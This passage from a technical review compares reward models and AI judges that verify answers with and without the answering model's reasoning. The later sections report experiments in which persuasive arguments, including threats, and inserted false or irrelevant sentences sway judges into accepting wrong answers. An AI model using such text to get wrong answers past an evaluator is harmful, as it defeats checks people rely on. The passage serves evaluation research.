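| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The classifier PRM no longer led, and the two classifiers always scored within a point of each other. The generative ORM beat the next best design by 2 to 5 points for every answering model. It also did best on GPQA's science questions, which the verifiers had not trained on. On medical and legal questions, both generative designs clearly beat the classifiers. With Llama 3.1 70B, the largest answering model, the classifiers were hardly better than majority voting.

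The abstract describes the generative PRM as "not competitive", which seems too harsh given these results. When choosing among 16 solutions, it was less than a percentage point behind the classifier PRM for three answering models and about a point ahead for the other two. It was further behind with fewer solutions. For example, when choosing among four solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 58.9%, compared with 61.2% for the classifier PRM.

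The generative ORM had two advantages besides its design. It learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the classifiers learned only from labels. It also wrote ten checks of each trace, which took over a hundred times as long as running the classifiers. These advantages don't matter to a developer who only wants the most accurate of the four verifiers, but because of them, the result doesn't show how much writing out a check helps by itself.

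Human experts labeled the steps in the mathematics data, but Llama 3.1 70B labeled those in the other subjects, so the PRM could have lost its lead because of the subjects or because of worse step labels. To test the effect of label errors, the researchers randomly flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data. The classifier PRM was highly sensitive to this, and the generative PRM much less so. They also replaced about 60% of the multi-domain step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 16 solutions, this raised the classifier PRM's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, so either label errors weren't the main problem or the new labels also contained many errors.

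Lee and colleagues also blame the length of the traces. They grouped the test traces by number of steps and found that both PRMs got considerably worse relative to the ORMs as traces got longer. They then calculated the correlation, across subjects, between the average number of steps and the verifier's improvement over majority voting.

| Design | Correlation with number of steps |
|---|---|
| Classifier ORM | 0.32 |
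| Classifier PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative ORM | 0.40 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation meets that threshold, so the grouped traces are better evidence.

The filter for training checks could explain part of the generative PRM's trouble with length, but it is probably not the main cause. It keeps a PRM check only if every step verdict matches its label, so fewer checks of long traces survive. It kept 28% of the checks for the generative PRM overall, and only 13.5% in engineering, compared with 51% overall for the generative ORM. The PRM therefore trained on shorter traces than those in the test, and on about half as many examples as the ORM. But when the researchers relaxed the filter, it kept 45.5% of the checks, and the PRM's accuracy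 with 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain at least one wrong step but still end in the correct answer. Reasoning models often produce such traces, for example by correcting an earlier mistake. A process reward model that has learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong will tend to reject them.

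The PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions. Increasing the underlying model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters helped the ORMs but made the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger PRMs had learned the assumption about later steps more thoroughly. The ORMs' better results can't be due to answer labels, because these ORMs had also learned that a trace with a wrong step is incorrect.

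This test partly measures leniency, because every answer in the subset is correct and a verifier that accepts everything would get a perfect score. Some of the solutions also don't really recover from an error. They contain a harmless slip or reach the answer by luck, like many of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. A verifier meant to catch faulty reasoning is often right to reject such solutions.

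### Checking the steps of proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to match, and a gap is still an error even if later lines are correct. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test verifiers on proofs. They collected 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, which took over 500 hours. A step counted as correct only if it was true and sufficiently justified, and any step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

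The researchers tested 29 verifiers. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of them on single steps and on whole solutions, where 50 is chance. The last column gives a ProcessBench-style score for finding the first error.

| Verifier | Single steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 77.6 | 34.3 |
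| UniversalPRM-7B | 64.2 | 54.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 37.3 |

The top three models in the table are general reasoning models without special training as verifiers, and the other two are PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. On single steps and whole solutions, it did worse than Qwen3-8B, a model about a ninth of its size.

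The comparison is not entirely fair to PRMs. A PRM trained only on steps up to the first error, or on labels that measure whether a step could still lead to the right answer, was not trained on this test's grading rules. Testing only whether the PRM finds the first error avoids the problem with later steps, but still applies a stricter standard of justification than its training did.

The weaker general models failed because they accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 here. In one case, a solution proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held in general. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

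Reasoning longer before the verdict raised gpt-oss-120B's score on single steps, calculated the same way as the ProcessBench score, from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. Voting did help in ScalePRM, possibly because the solutions there came from a much weaker model. In Hard2Verify, the errors of the weakest answering model, Claude Sonnet 4, were the easiest to catch.

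Verifiers often scored higher at finding the first error when asked for a verdict on every step than when asked directly for the first error. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6, so it makes sense for developers to try both prompts with their own verifier.

### Do outcome reward models use the steps?

An ORM might only have memorised which answers go with which questions. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that reach the correct answer despite containing an error. They kept the question and the last step, which contains the answer, and replaced all the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. If the ORMs used only the answer, this should have made little difference. Their performance dropped sharply, and it dropped more for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the smaller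 ones.

The test shows that the ORMs rely on the steps, but it does not measure the gain from reading them. Steps about another problem are a good reason to doubt an answer, and the ORMs' training data contained no such mismatches. Because all the answers in the test are correct, any added doubt lowers the score. To measure the gain, a developer would have to train a verifier on questions and answers alone, which might do just as well as the ORMs did with the original steps.

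A verifier can also rely on the steps without checking them against the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that cutting off part of the question hardly changed reward models' scores or rankings, while removing reasoning steps changed the rankings substantially. Changing the numbers in the question did affect the scores, probably because they no longer matched the numbers in the solution. A verifier that mainly checks whether a solution is consistent would have trouble detecting that two of Cindy's books are missing.

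### Verifiers trained with and without the reasoning

In two studies, researchers trained separate verifiers to check answers with and without the model's reasoning. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions were correct. One version received the whole response, which averaged 198 tokens and included long working for some mathematics questions. Another received only the question and the chosen letter, and a third received only the question. They trained each version once on a single model's responses and once on responses from eight models. The table gives the results for answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

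| The verifier sees | Accuracy, one model's responses | AUROC, one model's responses | Accuracy, eight models' responses | AUROC, eight models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and whole response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

Reading the response raised accuracy by 4.7 points for the verifier trained on one model's answers and by 3.1 points for the one trained on eight models' answers. With about 3,500 test answers, differences of this size are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. Training the answer-only verifier on eight models' answers instead of one's helped it almost as much as reading the response did. Its AUROC rose to 0.852, compared with 0.857 for the verifier that read whole responses but was trained on only one model.

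Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from reading the whole response to its phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and just "4". The experiment can't separate the effect of phrasing from that of the reasoning's content, because the whole response contains both. Testing verifiers on paraphrased responses could help separate them. The verifiers also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first and did not see the answering model's confidence. An answer-only verifier that could reason and see that confidence might close much of the gap.

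*R2E-Gym* (2025) made a similar comparison for software. An AI agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The answer is a patch, or set of changes to the code, and the trace is the agent's whole session, with its thoughts, commands and their output. The researchers trained 14-billion-parameter verifiers on different parts of this record and had each verifier pick one of the 26 patches for each problem.

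| The verifier sees | Accuracy of its verdicts | Problems solved by the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |
| Session without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch and whole session | 71.8% | 42.8% |

A single attempt by the agent solved 34.4% of the problems. The verifier that saw only the patch raised this by about 3 percentage points, and the one that read the whole session raised it by about 8.

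The researchers conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, and warn that these can mislead it. In one failed attempt, the verifier gave the most attention to the agent's own statements that the fix worked. But the table suggests that the thoughts contributed only 1.4 of the 5.2 points gained in problems solved. The rest came from the commands and their output, which can include the results of running the code. Those results are evidence from outside the model, which a mathematics trace without tools lacks. Most of the gain in the accuracy of the verdicts, however, came from the thoughts.

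Trained verifiers for code now routinely read the whole session. *SWE-RM* (2025), an outcome reward model that outputs only a yes or a no, accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but that limit doesn't show how much of the text it needs to reach a verdict.

Reading the reasoning also gave a modest gain in a comparison that involved no training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored GSM8K solutions by how strongly a second model's probabilities disagreed with the first model's text. Across eight pairs of models, the average AUROC was 0.663 for the full reasoning trace and 0.618 for the final answer alone. For two of the pairs, the answer alone did at least as well.

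## Asking a language model to judge with and without the reasoning

Tu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of language-model judges' verdicts with and without the reasoning trace. Such judges need no special training. The answers came from Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and from DeepSeek-V3.1. The study used 500 questions each from Natural Questions (which asks for single facts), HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts), GSM8K and MATH-500. The ten judges ranged from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

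The prompt told the judge to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. An "uncertain" counted as a rejection, even if the judge thought the answer was probably right.

### Stricter, but no better at telling answers apart

On Natural Questions, 116 of Qwen3-8B's 500 answers were correct. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all 500 answers. The error rates and d' values in this table are calculated from their published figures, with wrong acceptances divided by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong and wrong rejections by the 23.2% that were correct. Each cell gives the result without the trace, then with it.

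| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Discriminability (d') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
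| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Tu and colleagues classify the last three judges as strong, based on their size and how well they answer the questions themselves, and the other seven as weak. They conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. The accuracy column supports this, but the error rates suggest that the trace instead made Claude stricter. With the trace, Claude caught many more wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. This raised its accuracy because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. Its acceptance criterion (c) rose from −0.37 to 0.64, while Qwen3-8B's fell from −0.50 to −1.39.

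Discriminability (d') fell for all ten judges, including the four that the table leaves out. Claude's drop could easily be chance, because with only 116 correct answers the standard error of the change is about 0.23, ignoring the pairing. The ten judges also saw the same answers, so their results aren't independent. And a large shift in the criterion can change d' even if discriminability stays the same, when the two distributions aren't equally wide as d' assumes. The safest conclusion is that the traces made the judges stricter or more lenient, with no sign that they helped any judge separate correct answers from wrong ones.

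If the equal-width assumption holds, Claude could have done about as well without the trace. With a d' of 1.88 and a cut-off strict enough to reject 44% of correct answers, it would have caught about 96% of the wrong ones, compared with 92% when it read the trace. But a developer can't adjust the cut-off of a judge that replies with a single word, and the stricter verdicts are valuable for some uses. Reading the trace raised the share of Claude's accepted answers that were correct from 49% to 69%, although Claude accepted only 94 answers instead of 215. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34% to 25%, barely above the 23.2% that a developer would get by accepting everything.

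The changed verdicts show the same contrast. After reading the traces, Qwen3-8B accepted 170 wrong answers that it had rejected before. Claude accepted only 3 wrong answers that it had rejected before, and rejected 83 that it had accepted.

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 also became stricter, and both lost a little accuracy. GPT-4o accepted 16% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, down from 21%, but rejected 38% of the correct ones, up from 21%. The published HotpotQA figures for Claude cannot be right. Claude's acceptance rates and shares of wrongly accepted answers are identical to those of Llama 3.1 8B, and the number of wrong acceptances calculated from the other two columns is negative.

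### Traces from a stronger answering model

Claude's improvement on Natural Questions appeared only with Qwen3-8B's answers. The next table, also calculated from the published figures, compares the four answering models.

| Answering model | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted by GPT-4o | Wrong answers accepted by Claude | Correct answers rejected by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 30% → 29% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
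| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 29% → 37% | 4% → 1% | 64% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 32% → 38% | 2% → 2% | 71% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 17% → 87% | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

(The published share of Qwen3-14B's answers that Claude wrongly accepted with the trace is 10.0%, but the other columns imply 1.0%, which the table uses.)

DeepSeek's traces made every judge that read them less accurate. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart, not just more lenient. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

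An alternative explanation is that a better model's mistakes are harder to catch however the developer presents them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern when 15 models judged one another's solutions and could reason before giving a verdict. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then build on it consistently.

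Zhou and colleagues always showed the judge the whole solution, so their results can't show whether the answer or the reasoning misled it. Tu and colleagues also tested the judge with the answers alone. In that test, GPT-4o rejected 83% of DeepSeek's wrong answers and 70% of Qwen3-8B's, so DeepSeek's mistakes were, if anything, easier to spot. When it also saw the traces, it rejected 13% of DeepSeek's and 71% of Qwen3-8B's, so in this case the reasoning made DeepSeek's mistakes hard to catch.

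Claude's results for the two middle rows are less trustworthy. Without any traces, it rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers but 64% of Qwen3-14B's. The answers to such questions are a few words long, and it is hard to see why the larger model's correct answers would look so much worse. Some setting may have changed between the runs. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

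Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well a model solved problems and how well it judged solutions. But on mathematics problems that the models solved only 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, even for the strongest judges. One reason is that judges often compare a solution with their own answer, which can be wrong. On hard problems, the judge made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution.

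### Mathematics answers

On GSM8K, reading the traces raised the accuracy of all ten judges on Qwen3-8B's answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging its own answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. With the traces, it rejected 1 correct answer, down from 112, but accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. Accepting every answer would have been right 94.0% of the time. The best judge reached 95.0%, five more correct verdicts than accepting everything.

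The traces probably helped here, since a judge that has to reply at once can't do much arithmetic. GLM-4-Z1-32B, a model trained to reason before replying, rejected 57% of the correct answers without a trace and 13% with one. But 30 wrong answers are too few to show how much the traces reduced error detection.

The balanced MATH-500 set, with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B, is a better test. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

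| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Correct answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% → 57.9% | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% → 56.4% | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% → 56.4% | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% → 90.0% | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |

All four judges did worse with the traces. On the full MATH-500 set, where 84.8% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B had seemed to improve with them, from 85.0% to 86.6%. The results differ because Qwen3-8B is more lenient when it sees the traces, and leniency raises accuracy when most answers are correct.

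The table leaves out Llama 3.1 8B and Claude because Llama 3.1 8B's published results with the trace are identical to Claude's without it in all four columns. At least one of these sets of results is probably a copying error. Claude's two accuracy figures on the full set also seem to be swapped. The paper gives a rise from 77.8% to 89.4%, but the error columns imply a fall from 89.4% to 77.8%.

### Sentences that have nothing to do with the question

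Tu and colleagues added irrelevant true or false statements to Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | No trace | Original trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start | False statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
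| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Adding four true sentences to the start of the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate to about what it was with no trace. The strong judges' acceptance rates fell by an even larger proportion. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. It must have been rejecting at least 45% of the correct answers with the original trace, and it rejected nearly all of them with the added sentences.

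The same statements usually had less effect at the end of the trace. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument that begins with an error but forgive an error that comes after the main steps. They see the results as evidence that judges respond to fluency, since the statements are true and only interrupt the flow. But a judge might reasonably suspect that a trace containing facts about the Pacific Ocean is corrupted or belongs to another question. The published results don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the added suspicion was useful.

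False statements generally lowered acceptance further, but not always. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers with true statements at the start, 7.8% in the version labelled as having three false statements, and 23.4% in the version labelled as having all false statements. Incorrect labels may be part of the reason. In the paper's appendix, the "all false" text still correctly describes the Pacific as the largest ocean, while the "three false" text describes it as the smallest.

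### Models that judge their own answers

In another test on Natural Questions, each Qwen3 model gave an answer and a verdict on it in the same reply. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers this way. When it judged its answers separately, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, accepting 71.5% in the same reply, 70.9% separately with the trace and 60.2% separately without it. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning misleads a model in the same way whether the model judges itself in the same reply or acts as a separate judge. Qwen3-32B provides little evidence for or against this conclusion, because as a separate judge it accepted almost the same share of answers with the trace (83.9%) and without it (85.1%).

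All the judges in this test were Qwen3 models, which may miss the same errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models judging their own answers with judges from the same family and from other families. They used open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, and let the judges reason first. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose when only accepted answers were counted. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when the judge came from another family. Models that solved more problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

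Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they have already checked their work, so the mistakes that remain are ones their own checks missed. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They also found that a model accepted another model's errors more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

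*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) changed only the judge. Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a judge read one solution for each distinct answer, checked its assumptions against the problem, and decided which solutions were sound. If it found none sound, the majority answer stood.

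| Judge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form judging | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy relative to majority voting, in percentage points. (JEEBench contains problems from an Indian university entrance exam, and half of the problems in each set were altered versions of the originals.)

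To explain the losses, Agrawal and colleagues calculated how much evidence a favourable verdict provides:

Λ = share of correct answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted

In their GSM8K development data, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. Those odds are about 3.5 and 0.11, so choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer is justified only if Λ is above roughly 32. Λ was only 1.6 when the small models judged themselves, and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. The figures from Tu and colleagues on Natural Questions give a Λ of 1.7 without the trace and 1.1 with it for Qwen3-8B, and 3.2 without it and 7.4 with it for Claude.

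The self-judging models often looked at the right part of the problem but still misread it. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model copied this condition and then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

This experiment doesn't show that self-judging is the whole problem, because gpt-oss-120b is also much larger, comes from another family and has reasoning training. It had helped to select the altered problems, though it still gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the originals. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test how well gpt-oss-120b answers the original problems itself, which might be a better use of it than judging.

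Two studies of self-preference qualify these results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that part of the measured bias comes from uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which answer is right may choose a wrong one even if another model wrote it. The paper therefore uses a baseline in which another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's own.

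### When only the weaker model is right

A judge may also favour answers from models that are usually better. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem, each with its reasoning, and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The judges reasoned before deciding. When exactly one solution was correct, the best judge on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B, identified it 78% of the time.

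Accuracy varied widely around that average, depending on which model was correct. When only the generally better model had the correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes judged with almost perfect accuracy. When only the weaker model had it, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly. To test whether style could explain the verdicts, they trained simple classifiers on word choice or on sequences of parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The classifiers correctly predicted about 70–75% of the verdicts without checking any mathematics.

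This doesn't prove that the judges were following style. Better models write differently and are also right more often, so the verdicts of a judge that checked every step would also correlate with style. Questions that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are also unusual. A judge may fail on them because it makes the same mistake as the strong model, as the results of Krumdick and colleagues would suggest. Testing the judges on answers alone could help separate these explanations, but the judges always saw the reasoning.

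Stephan and colleagues found that a better way to choose an answer, on average, was to have the judge solve the problem too and take a majority vote of the three answers. The judges were much more reliable at identifying which model was better overall, a task in which favouring the better model does no harm.

### Newer judges that can think first

The main limitation of the experiment by Tu and colleagues is that the judges had to give their verdicts without first working through the problem. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger.

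Sun and colleagues let newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, think before grading mathematics solutions. Every model caught nearly all the solutions with wrong answers and recognised at least 90.5% of the fully correct ones. The researchers classified the judges' reasoning and found that judges often solved the problem independently and compared answers. A judge that works this way gets little from the trace on problems it can solve, and these models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. But the researchers did not confirm this by having the judges grade answers alone. The wrong solutions may also be easier to catch than natural mistakes, because a model was told to write them.

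Thinking first may also make a judge harder to mislead. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the researchers made the worse of two responses longer and checked whether the judge's preference stayed the same. Qwen 3 4B was consistent 74% of the time without thinking and 83% with it. But *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models could also be swayed by a phrase as simple as "let me think" placed between two options.

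Cai and colleagues made the closest newer comparison of judging with and without an explanation, using image questions. Plausible explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more willing to accept an answer. The exceptions were two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50, depending on the type of explanation, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty filler, so much of that improvement may have had nothing to do with the explanations' content.

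## When plausible reasoning makes wrong answers pass

A model's reasoning trace leads to one answer, so nearly every line supports that answer, whether or not it is correct. For example, the three steps about Cindy's books lead to the wrong answer, 13, as smoothly as a correct solution leads to 17.

How much a sound-looking trace should count depends on how often wrong answers have one too. Suppose 90% of the traces for correct answers look sound, and so do 80% of those for wrong answers. A sound-looking trace then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If 60% of the answers are correct, a sound-looking trace raises the probability only from 60% to 63%. A verifier that assumes only 30% of wrong answers have sound-looking traces will triple the odds and arrive at 82%. It will overestimate the probability by the same amount for every answer with a sound-looking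 trace, whether the answer is correct or wrong.

In signal detection terms, such a trace lowers the suspicion score of every answer by about the same amount, k. The bell curves for right and wrong answers both move down while the cut-off stays in place, so discriminability (d') is unchanged and the acceptance criterion (c) falls by k. Raising the cut-off by k instead would produce exactly the same error rates.

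### The same answers with different explanations

Cai and colleagues tested this with 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a short reasoning trace and an answer for each question, and 96 of the answers were wrong. It then wrote a plain justification of each answer without seeing the trace. It also wrote persuasive arguments using 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats and appeals to authority. The 14 judges rated each answer on a four-point scale, and the researchers counted "definitely incorrect" and "probably incorrect" as rejections. The table gives the averages.

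| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

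The judges' error-detection rate fell by 13.8 points with the traces and 12.7 points with the plain justifications. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their accuracy fell by less than two points. The shift in c is clear for all three kinds of plausible text. The 95% interval for the change in d' with the traces runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so the traces could have modestly improved or slightly reduced the judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

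The traces came with the answers, while GPT-5.4 mini wrote the justifications afterwards, but the two had almost the same effect. These judges therefore gained little or nothing from seeing the reasoning that came with an answer rather than a later defence of it. But the traces were only 80 to 100 words long, so they resemble written solutions more than raw thinking with its doubts and false starts.

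Plausible text also led judges to reverse confident verdicts. With it, they accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted only 10% of those answers when they saw filler instead, so most of the reversals were not random.

Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and on average they could answer only 52.1% of the questions themselves. But the effect also appeared on an easier set of questions about objects in everyday scenes. There, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification, while their false-rejection rate fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. These averages imply a drop in c of about 0.54. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the judges rejected only 50.3% of the wrong answers. The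 box correctly marked where the object was, but it didn't show that the object was the right answer.

Knowing the answer gave the judges some protection against persuasive arguments. On another set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, these arguments lowered their error-detection rate from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, but its error-detection rate still fell by 6.2 points. The judges were shown only wrong answers to these questions, so the results can't show whether they became more lenient or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

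Traces raised the ratings of wrong answers more when the prompt combined the answer and the explanation into one response, which is how judges often receive solutions. For six open judges, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average increase was 20.2 points in the combined format and 13.6 points when the prompt presented the answer and the explanation separately.

### What the control texts rule out

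The filler didn't make judges more lenient, so a longer prompt or text that sounds like an explanation can't be enough to cause the leniency. Traces from other questions made all 14 judges stricter, so judges apparently become more lenient only when the text contains an argument for the particular answer they are checking.

How strongly the text supports the answer seems to matter less. The plain justifications supported their answers more strongly than the traces did (average estimated probability 0.695 versus 0.489), but the traces had a slightly larger effect.

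The judges did use the images, since d' fell in 40 of 44 comparisons when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that images helped much less when judges chose between two answers. On one benchmark, removing the image lowered accuracy by less than three points. The judges tended to choose the more detailed answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when people had rejected that answer. Making both answers equally long reduced this gap for GPT-4o from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it. But judging prompts often ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so some of the preference for detail may come from following instructions.

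Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Cai and colleagues had three models rate the rhetoric in each text from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not correlate with the effect on the judges. Threats had the highest rating and lowered the error-detection rate by 15.2 points, while a technique that packs in information had the lowest rating and lowered the rate by 14.4 points. But no technique reached an average rating of 3, and the researchers had told the model that wrote the arguments not to invent visual details, so more aggressive or dishonest persuasion might lower error detection further.

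### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% with a trace. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every plausible text and with the filler. Cai and colleagues conclude that a text's support for the answer had no effect on this judge beyond the effect of having any text at all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to answer the questions doesn't explain its resistance to the traces. Gemini 3 Flash answered more questions correctly (73.9% compared with 65.0%), but the traces lowered its error-detection rate from 40.6% to 30.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been more resistant because it did more checking before its verdict. The researchers set each commercial judge's thinking to the lowest available level, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. However, they didn't test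 Gemini 3.1 Pro at other levels.

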